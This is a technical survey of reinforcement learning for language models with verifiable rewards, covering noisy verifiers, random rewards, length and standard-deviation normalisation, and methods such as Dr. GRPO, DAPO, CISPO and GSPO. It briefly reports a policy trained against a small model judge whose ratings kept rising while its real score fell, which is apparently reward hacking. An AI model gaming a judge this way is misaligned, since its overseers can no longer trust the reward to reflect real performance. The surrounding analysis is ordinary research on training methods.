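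How errors are spread within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and compared two ways of reversing 10% of the results. Reversing single responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so when 10% of groups are reversed, the average over many groups is still 80% of the true advantage. If all the responses in a group earned the same reward, reversing them all leaves every advantage at zero. These comparisons rest on only two to six runs per setting.

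Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models as judges. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's ratings kept rising.

### Wrong reference answers and random rewards

A wrong reference answer produces the same error every time the problem comes up. Earlier work had reported that models improved almost as much with all-wrong reference answers as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those "wrong" answers and found that at least 16% were right. When trained on the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct references, and no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the required format. The wrong references were the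 model's own frequent mistakes, so training reinforced them.

Real data has the same problem. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for writing database queries, and training on the original version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy. However, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated reference answers that were almost all wrong, while Llama models tended to learn the wrong answers. That study used its verifier to identify wrong answers, so some of them may also have been right.

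Gupta and Joshi report that in the 2025 study *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen gain is unexpected because a completely random reward gives $a+b = 1$, so it should teach the model nothing.

One explanation is that clipping drops a token's update for only one sign of the advantage, so random updates no longer cancel and training can strengthen habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead points to contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families too, and argues that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal.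 *Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that the gains depend on how well the model could already do the task.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical responses with identical random rewards but got different results, so the choice of which responses were rewarded can't be the only cause. The cause is still disputed, but gains from random rewards show little about whether a verifier is good enough.

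### Correcting for known errors

If the two error rates are known, a simple formula removes the distortion from the average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward $\tilde r$ by

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.20, an accepted response gets 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0. In GRPO the correction has no effect by itself, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation instead. In the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by a standard deviation, the correction only makes every update larger by the same factor. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty but also increases the noise.

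With $a$ = 0.4 and $b$ = 0.5, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on grade-school maths from 48.4% to 56.3%, far below the 74.3% reached with correct rewards. With real reward models, whose error rates were estimated from a labelled sample, the largest gain was 6.7 points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate. A small model estimates this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

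Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the response is right. Zhu and Kang tested the second one on wrong reference answers, and it did not help even when they supplied the true error rates. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that the verifier's scores are generally not enough to identify which wrong responses it accepts, so a correction needs separate checks of correctness. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier once every ten training steps was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step.

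Correcting the verdicts directly is often simpler. *TinyV* uses a small language model to recheck only the responses that the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each step take 6% longer.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

GRPO copies an error in the score to every token. In the earlier group, 4 of the 16 responses were right, and each of those had an advantage of 1.73. If the verifier rejects one of them, that response's advantage becomes −0.48. In a response of 10,000 tokens, all 10,000 updates would have the wrong sign, including those for the steps that led to the right answer.

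When a verifier with a 20% error rate gives a single verdict on a 10,000-token response, a wrong verdict reverses the sign of all 10,000 token updates. This happens to about one correct response in five. If each token had a separate verdict with the same error rate, about 2,000 updates in every correct response would have the wrong sign. The average is the same in both cases, so random errors still only shrink the average gradient. But a batch of 512 such responses contains about five million token updates and only 512 verdicts, so having more tokens per response does not help average out the verifier's mistakes.

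The number of independent verdicts can be smaller still. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight responses and found that errors cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53, although differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of it. By the standard formula, eight verdicts with that correlation are worth about 1.7 independent ones. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, the model merely learns nothing from that problem.

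Systematic scoring errors are worse for long responses, because a habit of layout or wording can recur hundreds of times in one response, and a false positive reinforces every occurrence. Dividing the score among the tokens does not correct a wrong score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy score this way can even amplify its uncertainty, and they divide the score among sentences first.

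## March 2025: how averaging over tokens changes what is optimised

GRPO does not follow the exact gradient even on fresh responses, because it divides each response's contribution by the response's length and each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. In March 2025, two teams published proposals four days apart to change the division by length, and one also proposed removing the division by standard deviation.

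### Dividing by length

Suppose 4 of 16 responses to a problem are right, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. One wrong response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. GRPO divides −0.58 by the response's length, so each token gets −0.0058 in the short response and a tenth as much, −0.00058, in the long one. The exact gradient would give every token the same penalty, whatever the response's length. Tokens in short right responses also get a larger push upwards than tokens in long ones, so training favours short right responses and long wrong ones.

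This can even lower the success rate, as Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, proved with a policy that has only three possible responses, each with its own logit:

| Response | Probability | Length | Exact average update | Average update after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.1 | 100 | −0.09 | −0.0019 |
| Right, short | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
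| Right, long | 0.8 | 100 | 0.08 | −0.0071 |

The exact update raises the probability of both correct responses. After the division, the short response gets by far the largest push, and its gain in probability comes mostly from the long response, which is also correct. The wrong response's logit falls by less than the average logit does, so its probability rises.

Such a reversal requires extreme differences in length. With these probabilities, the long responses must be at least 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab checked 1,176 policies of this kind and found no reversals at a length ratio of 10 and reversals in 13% of them at a ratio of 100. At smaller ratios, the update can still differ from the exact direction, but it raises the success rate.

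Schwab also showed that if all right responses have one length and all wrong ones have another, the division changes the size of the average update but not its direction. The bias therefore comes from differences in length among the right responses or among the wrong ones, and wrong responses being longer than right ones is not enough to cause it.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If 1 response in a group of 16 is right, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 and the right response gets an advantage of 3.87. If 8 are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each right response gets an advantage of 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. The division multiplies the update by about four for the hard problem and by two for the evenly split one. It has the same effect on very easy problems, where a single failure among 16 responses gets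 an advantage of −3.87.

For any one problem with a fixed answer, dividing by the standard deviation essentially changes the step size. *ReAPO* (2026) makes this point for large groups, where the standard deviation depends only on the success rate. The bias appears across problems, because training on every problem updates the same weights and the division changes how much each problem counts. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO maximises an increasing function of each problem's success rate $p$ instead of the rate itself. For large groups, this function is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, the integral of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An improvement from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. This differs from maximising the average success rate, but it is not unreasonable, since doing better on any problem still counts as progress.

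Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage when outcomes are random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division gave well-calibrated predictions. To see how this can happen, suppose an event occurs 70% of the time, the model predicts 0.7, and the reward is a squared-error score. When the event occurs, the score pushes the prediction up in proportion to 0.3, and when it doesn't, the score pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. The pushes balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. The division makes both pushes the same size, so the upward ones outnumber the downward ones 70 to 30 and the prediction climbs towards 1.

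On ordinary tasks, the effect of removing the standard deviation depends on how much the rewards vary. *Part I* (2025), an experimental comparison of common training tricks, found that removing it made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all rewards are alike, but made little difference where rewards varied more.

### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified both biases and removed both divisions. Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. This advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor. They also found that five popular open-source PPO implementations divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not. Some of this code predates GRPO.

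*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, kept the standard deviation but divided by the total number of tokens in the group. It argued that per-response averaging penalises gibberish and repetition too weakly in very long responses, and is slow to reinforce good reasoning in them.

The table compares the weight each rule gives a token, before multiplying by the advantage. It assumes a group of two responses, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, and a constant of 2,000 for Dr. GRPO.

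| Method | What it divides by | Token in the short response | Token in the long response | Long response's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | number of responses × own length | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| DAPO | total tokens in the group | 0.00091 | 0.00091 | 91% |
| Dr. GRPO | number of responses × constant | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 91% |

With the same advantages, DAPO and Dr. GRPO update this group in the same direction, but their step sizes differ because DAPO's divisor grows as responses get longer and Dr. GRPO's does not. AdamW, the usual optimiser, reduces the effect of a gradual, uniform change like this because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient. The weighting of responses can also depend on the software. Lambert notes that the balance between short and long responses can flip when a program splits a batch into parts and adds up their gradients.

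### Do wrong answers get longer?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the diagnosis, but because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

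Liu and colleagues' measurements of DeepSeek-R1-Zero are weaker evidence. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones 4,965, but in the base model, before reinforcement learning, the averages were 1,039 and 621. Both kinds of answer grew about eightfold, so their ratio hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because harder questions need longer answers and also cause more mistakes.

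*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on length is modest in GRPO, because right and wrong responses contribute about equally and pull length in opposite directions. It argues that the effect is stronger in GSPO, which also divides by length and clips far more tokens.

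### Equal weights are noisier

Dividing by length has the benefit of reducing noise. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one maths question and found that the variance of a response's gradient grows roughly in proportion to the response's length. By their formulas, the equal token weights of DAPO and Dr. GRPO always give a gradient that is at least as noisy, relative to its size, as the one GRPO's weights give. For the pair of responses with 100 and 1,000 tokens, it is 1.7 times as noisy, so averaging the noise down to the same level would take three times as many responses.

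He and colleagues proposed weighting responses by the inverse of their length, as GRPO does, and then rescaling the weights to a constant total. They describe the result as unbiased, but this assumes that a response's length is unrelated to the direction of its gradient, which is not true in Schwab's example. In its basic form, their method gives the responses in a group the same relative weights as GRPO, so it corrects the step size but does not remove any tilt. It still worked well in practice. On an arithmetic puzzle, adding a version of it to DAPO brought a three-billion-parameter model to 86.6% accuracy in 375 steps instead of 1,000.

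A biased update can also reach a higher reward than an unbiased one. Schwab trained a small artificial policy that started with an expected reward of 0.855. The length-normalised update first lowered the reward to about 0.850, while the exact update raised it steadily. By the end of training, the length-normalised update had reached 0.971 and the exact one 0.955.

### When each rule works better

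In May 2026, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared per-response averaging, token averaging and a rule of their own. Balanced aggregation averages over all the tokens in right responses and over all those in wrong ones separately, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each. They trained two models on two sets of maths problems for 500 steps, keeping the rest of DAPO the same. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent, at its peak and at the last step:

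| Model and training data | Per response | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

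The peak scores are close, and balanced aggregation has the best final score in three of the four settings. Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits models whose responses vary widely in length, provided right and wrong responses have similar average lengths. They conclude that per-response averaging suits models whose responses vary little in length but whose wrong responses are clearly longer than their right ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is closer to the first description and Qwen3-1.7B to the second. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, and per-response averaging finished ahead of token averaging in one of the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs.

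Token averaging gives wrong responses more total weight when they are longer, which Huang and colleagues call a bias. The exact gradient does this too, so it is not a bias in the statistical sense. Their own rule, balanced aggregation, also does well by that standard. It uses one divisor for all right responses and another for all wrong ones, which is all that Schwab's condition requires. In large groups it therefore keeps the exact gradient's direction on each problem, even when lengths vary among the right responses or among the wrong ones.

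*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that variation in response length matters. Per-response averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to the same prompt differed greatly in length, but stable on a model that had already learned from a stronger model to write long reasoning.

There is little evidence that the averaging rule causes collapse by itself. Huang and colleagues describe a "severe collapse" with token averaging, but accuracy in that run fell only from 48.4% to 43.5%, far short of losing half the reward. In DAPO's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, switching from per-response to token averaging raised the AIME 2024 score from 41% to 42% and made entropy and length grow less erratically. The team had already added a penalty for overlong responses, which may have reduced the effect of the switch. An ablation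 by Alibaba's Qwen team in December 2025 likewise found that dividing by length lowered the score but left training stable.

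## July 2025: collapse on long responses and the case for whole-response ratios

In June and July 2025, two Chinese companies reported that reinforcement learning broke down on very large models with long responses. MiniMax blamed clipping and the growing length of wrong answers. Alibaba's Qwen team blamed the token-level importance ratio, and argued that the ratio should be computed over the whole response because the reward is.

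### MiniMax-M1: lost tokens and garbled endings

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion weights, 45.9 billion of them active for each token. In early experiments, GRPO failed to produce long reasoning. MiniMax traced this to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", where a line of reasoning often changes direction. The base model gave these words low probabilities, and after the first update their ratios tended to be so high that clipping excluded them from later updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per round of sampling, so a token could be excluded from most of them.

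This affects rare tokens most. If the upper edge of the clip range is 1.2, a token that starts with probability 0.9 cannot cross it, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whereas a token that starts at 0.01 crosses it once its probability passes 0.012. DAPO had raised the upper edge to protect rare tokens, but MiniMax found this less effective with so many updates per round.

Its own remedy, CISPO, limits the ratio and keeps the token:

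$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,c)\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $c$ is the cap, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that the program treats the capped ratio as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. With a cap of 5, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 gets a weight of 2, and one whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.10 gets a weight of 5 instead of 10. If the advantage is positive, PPO's rule drops both tokens from the gradient.

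The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, as MiniMax acknowledges. CISPO also drops PPO's limit on updates, so it keeps adjusting a token's probability even after that probability has changed a lot. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many steps.

A different problem appeared when MiniMax raised the response length limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in each stage, the ends of responses became garbled. Wrong responses had grown faster than right ones and reached the limit sooner, so the last positions received mostly penalties. MiniMax blamed GRPO's normalisation of advantages together with token averaging, which gives long wrong responses more total weight.

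This account goes further than the evidence on averaging rules from 2025 and 2026, which shows little sign that the rules cause collapse on their own. Penalties on tokens that make no difference to the reward cancel out on average, so a surplus of penalties is not in itself a bias. They no longer cancel exactly when the algorithm caps or clips the ratios of old samples. MiniMax's explanation is therefore plausible for a run with 16 updates per round, but its fix does not isolate the cause because it combined several changes. The team cut off any response after 3,000 consecutive tokens above 99% probability, mixed per-response averaging into the objective, and lowered both the cap on the ratios and the limit on the size of the gradient.

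### The Qwen team's argument

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, reported collapses that they often could not reverse. Training still failed after they went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), retuned the clip range and other settings, allowed longer responses and switched to different problems. They give no count of these failures. A steady bias, constantly high noise or damage already present in the saved weights could explain why the restarts failed. A single unlucky batch is an unlikely cause, since a restart would normally avoid it.

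Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse by looking at the importance ratios, which are supposed to correct for responses from an older policy. They argue that this correction works only when it averages over many samples from the same distribution. GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution, because each prefix in a long response normally occurs once. They conclude that the token ratio cannot make the correction and only adds noise, which accumulates over a long response and which clipping makes worse.

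They conclude from this that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". A verifier scores the whole response, so the ratio and the clipping should apply to the whole response too. Lambert gives the same reason for the method and adds a more practical one, that token ratios are often numerically unstable.

### GSPO beside GRPO

The resulting method is Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO. It replaces the token ratios with one ratio per response:

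$$s_i = \big(\rho_{i,1}\,\rho_{i,2}\cdots\rho_{i,T}\big)^{1/T},\qquad T=|y_i|$$

The product in brackets is the full importance ratio of the response. GSPO takes its root, with the number of tokens as the degree, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. Equivalently, the logarithm of $s_i$ is the average of the logarithms of the token ratios. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges. The objective is

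$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

Leaving clipping aside, the gradients of the two methods are

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

$$\text{GSPO:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

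The only difference between the formulas is that GRPO multiplies each token's term by that token's own ratio, while GSPO multiplies all the terms by one ratio shared across the response. Both divide by length, so GSPO has the same length bias that Dr. GRPO removes. On fresh samples every ratio is 1, so the two gradients are identical.

Suppose that in a response of 1,000 tokens, one token has become three times as probable and the others have not changed. The logarithm of 3 is 1.0986, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a GSPO ratio of about 1.0011. Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's clip range to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, so this response lies outside. The outcome depends on the sign of the advantage:

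| Advantage | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Drops the one token; the other 999 keep a weight of 1 | Drops all 1,000 tokens |
| Negative | Gives the one token a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 | Gives all 1,000 tokens a weight of 1.0011 |

In a response of 3,000 tokens, the same change would give a ratio of 1.00037, and GSPO would keep the response.

The Qwen team worried most about the problem in the bottom row. When the advantage is negative, clipping in GRPO puts no upper limit on a token's weight, so one token whose probability has jumped can get an outsized penalty. GSPO spreads the jump over the whole response.

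Some tasks call for different advantages within a response, for example when a model works in several turns. For these the team defined GSPO-token, which gives each token the ratio

$$s_{i,t} = \text{sg}(s_i)\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\big)}$$

The fraction always equals 1, so $s_{i,t}$ has the same value as $s_i$, but its gradient comes from the token's own probability. This lets each token have its own advantage. If all the advantages in a response are equal, GSPO-token and GSPO give the same update. *SAEPO* (2026), a method for assigning credit to individual tokens, uses GSPO-token with the original clip range.

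### The experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active per token. They had first fine-tuned the model on examples, and they split each batch of responses into four updates. GRPO's clip range, which they say they tuned carefully, ran from 0.8 to 1.27. With the same computation, GSPO trained stably and reached a higher training reward and higher scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. Qwen also used GSPO for the Instruct, Coder and Thinking versions of its Qwen3 models.

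The GRPO run in this comparison did not collapse. It used Routing Replay, which computes the ratios by running the current policy with the same experts that the old policy activated. In a separate test without Routing Replay, GRPO did not converge normally. The main comparison therefore shows that GSPO learned faster than a stabilised GRPO, without the extra memory and communication that Routing Replay needs.

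Routing Replay matters because updates change which experts a token passes through. In this 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts active for a given response differed after a single update. A token that passes through different experts can get a very different probability, even if the weights have hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues argue that the probability of the whole response is much steadier. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) shows that GSPO's ratio equals the old policy's perplexity on the response divided by the new policy's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The paper attributes the steadiness to taking the mean of the logarithms, which reduces the effect of outliers.

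The dampening is large but does not by itself keep responses within GSPO's narrow clip range. If 100 of 1,000 tokens change experts and each of their probabilities doubles or halves at random, the GSPO ratio will typically differ from 1 by about 0.7%. That is much less than a factor of two, but it is 17 times the distance from 1 to the upper edge of the clip range. GSPO would discard many such responses, which may explain some of its stability.

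This fits the team's observation that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use samples inefficiently. But discarding the responses that have drifted furthest from the current policy could help regardless of which ratio weights the rest. The paper doesn't include a run with GRPO's token weights and GSPO's rule for dropping responses, which would separate the two explanations.

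Expert switching is also a weak argument for matching the unit of the ratio to the unit of reward. The jumps in probability it causes come from how the model computes its output, so they would disturb token ratios just as much if a verifier scored every token separately.

### Is one draw too few?

The claim that a single draw cannot correct for an old policy is wrong as a statement about bias. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the next token $v$, at a fixed prefix,

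$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{old}}(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)}\,f(v) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,f(v)$$

The left side is the average result of drawing one token from the old policy and weighting it, and it equals the right side, the average under the current policy. This holds however few tokens are drawn, but an estimate from a single draw is noisy. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), a textbook, states that importance sampling is unbiased and that its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples.

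Those samples don't have to share a prefix. A training batch sums millions of weighted terms, each from a different next-token distribution, and their errors largely cancel. GSPO relies on the same averaging, because it also has only one draw of each response, from a far larger set of possibilities. The objection that one draw is too few for a token would therefore also apply to GSPO's use of one draw for a response.

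The remaining claim, about noise, depends on how much the ratios vary. In *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, a later paper from the Qwen team, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured this on more than a billion tokens from old samples. Token ratios clustered tightly around 1, and the variance of their logarithms within a response was usually below 0.02. If a ratio's size is unrelated to the gradient it multiplies, a variance of 0.02 makes a token's update only about 2% noisier. Over a long response, the extra noise and the existing noise grow together, so the extra noise stays at about 2% of the existing noise.

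The full ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance $v$, their product over $T$ tokens has variance $(1+v)^T-1$. With $v = 0.02$ and 1,000 tokens, the product's variance is about 400 million. An exact whole-response correction would therefore be far noisier than the token ratios that GSPO replaces.

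Gao and colleagues measured models at the start of reinforcement learning, when ratios may vary less than in a run about to collapse. They also found a wider spread in the mixture-of-experts model than in an ordinary one. Even when the typical variance is low, a few extreme ratios could do damage. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes a different harm from token ratios. When all tokens in a response share one advantage, the ratios act mainly as weights on the tokens. In successful responses, they give more weight to tokens whose probability has already risen and less to those that lag behind, which the paper links to entropy collapse. This effect would be systematic, unlike the noise the Qwen team described.

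### The root is not an exact correction

The principle of matching units does not lead to GSPO's formula either. On fresh samples, treating a response as one action or as many gives the same update, so a single reward does not require a single ratio. On old samples, if the response is treated as one action, the exact correction is the full product of its token ratios. GSPO takes a root of that product, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues point out that the result is a biased importance correction, like GRPO's token ratio. GRPO's ratio is biased because it leaves out the change in the prefix's probability.

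*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GSPO's bias as length-dependent. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 10,000, and every token in both has become 0.1% more probable. GSPO gives both responses a ratio of 1.001, but the full ratio is about 1.1 for the shorter response and about 22,000 for the longer one.

The clip range loosens with length in the same way. An upper edge of 1.0004 corresponds to a full ratio of about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 55 for 10,000. GSPO can therefore keep a long response that has become fifty times as probable and give it almost the same weight as one whose probability has not changed. In practice, the ratio mostly determines which responses GSPO leaves out and has little effect on the weights of the rest.

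A biased ratio can still be a good choice. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same kind of root for parts of a response, argues that the bias is worth accepting because, when updates are small, it stays within a known bound and the variance is much lower. GRPO's token ratio is usually defended in the same way, so the theory doesn't show which of the two biased ratios trains better.

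### What other teams found

GSPO does better in most outside tests, by margins that vary widely. The table shows average accuracy on maths benchmarks, in percent. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Source | Model | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.5 | 76.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0 | 59.1 |
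| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 |

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap. The score of its GRPO run dropped sharply between steps 200 and 500 and only partly recovered, ending below the model's pre-training-run score of 74.2%. The paper also tests GMPO, which takes a geometric mean of the token ratios as GSPO does but clips each token separately. GMPO was also stable and matched GSPO's score of 76.4%. The gain in this test therefore did not require clipping whole responses and more likely came from averaging the ratios.

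*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the matching principle. It compares GSPO, CISPO and DAPO's objective on a model with eight billion weights, and fits curves to estimate the success rate each would reach with unlimited computation. GSPO and CISPO did much better than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training. CISPO uses only token ratios, so a method can match GSPO without a whole-response ratio.

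The same team had trouble keeping GSPO stable. They needed a clip range about ten times as wide as the original, and several runs diverged midway. Going back to a checkpoint rescued the eight-billion-parameter model, but not Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. This resembles the irreversible collapse that the Qwen team had attributed to token-level ratios. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug, found none, and chose CISPO. With the rest of their recipe settled, including a fix for numerical precision, replacing CISPO with DAPO's objective made no clear difference to the final level of performance.

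In November 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that both GSPO and GRPO with Routing Replay collapsed early on the Qwen team's own model. They again started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, used the GSPO paper's settings and trained on maths problems. Their new method, SAPO, uses token ratios again but reduces a token's weight smoothly as its ratio moves away from 1. In the example with one tripled token and a positive advantage, SAPO would give that token a weight of about 1.26 and leave the other 999 at 1. GSPO would discard all 1,000. SAPO trained stably for longer and scored higher, although Gao and colleagues accept that any of these methods may eventually become unstable.

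They also varied how strongly SAPO dampens tokens with negative advantages. Training was most stable when SAPO dampened these tokens slightly more than those with positive advantages, and became markedly unstable when it dampened them less. Penalizing one token raises the scores of all the others in the vocabulary, most of which make no sense at that point in the text. The result is consistent with MiniMax's suspicion of penalties, and the remedy, stronger dampening, is again applied token by token.

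## August to November 2025: sampling and training programs that disagree

In August and September 2025, several teams reported that training could collapse even in runs that make only one update after each round of sampling. They traced the problem to training-inference mismatch, the difference between the probabilities that the sampling and training programs compute from the same weights. MiniMax had earlier blamed instability on clipping, and the Qwen team had blamed it on token-level importance ratios, but neither affects such runs.

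### The same weights, two policies

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the problem in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They compared vLLM, a popular program for fast text generation, with FSDP, a tool for training large models across many GPUs. For certain tokens, vLLM computed a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. Write $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ for the policy as the sampling program computes it and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ for the policy as the training program computes it. The average update is then

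$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE requires the sampling program and the training program to use the same policy. Suppose that, in the earlier example with three tokens, the sampling program writes A in the third position with probability 0.52, while the training program computes 0.50. The third token still has no effect on the reward, but without a baseline its average update is now biased, at 0.25 × (0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5) = 0.005 instead of 0. Because the two programs share their weights, the update moves both probabilities and may not close the gap between them. If the gap remains, the drift continues at the next step.

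A baseline removes the drift in this small example. In a real model, the drift returns after any prefix that usually leads to failure, because the average advantage there stays negative. If the errors raise a token's probability in some contexts and lower it in others, much of the drift cancels. The harm depends on both the size of the disagreement and how systematic it is.

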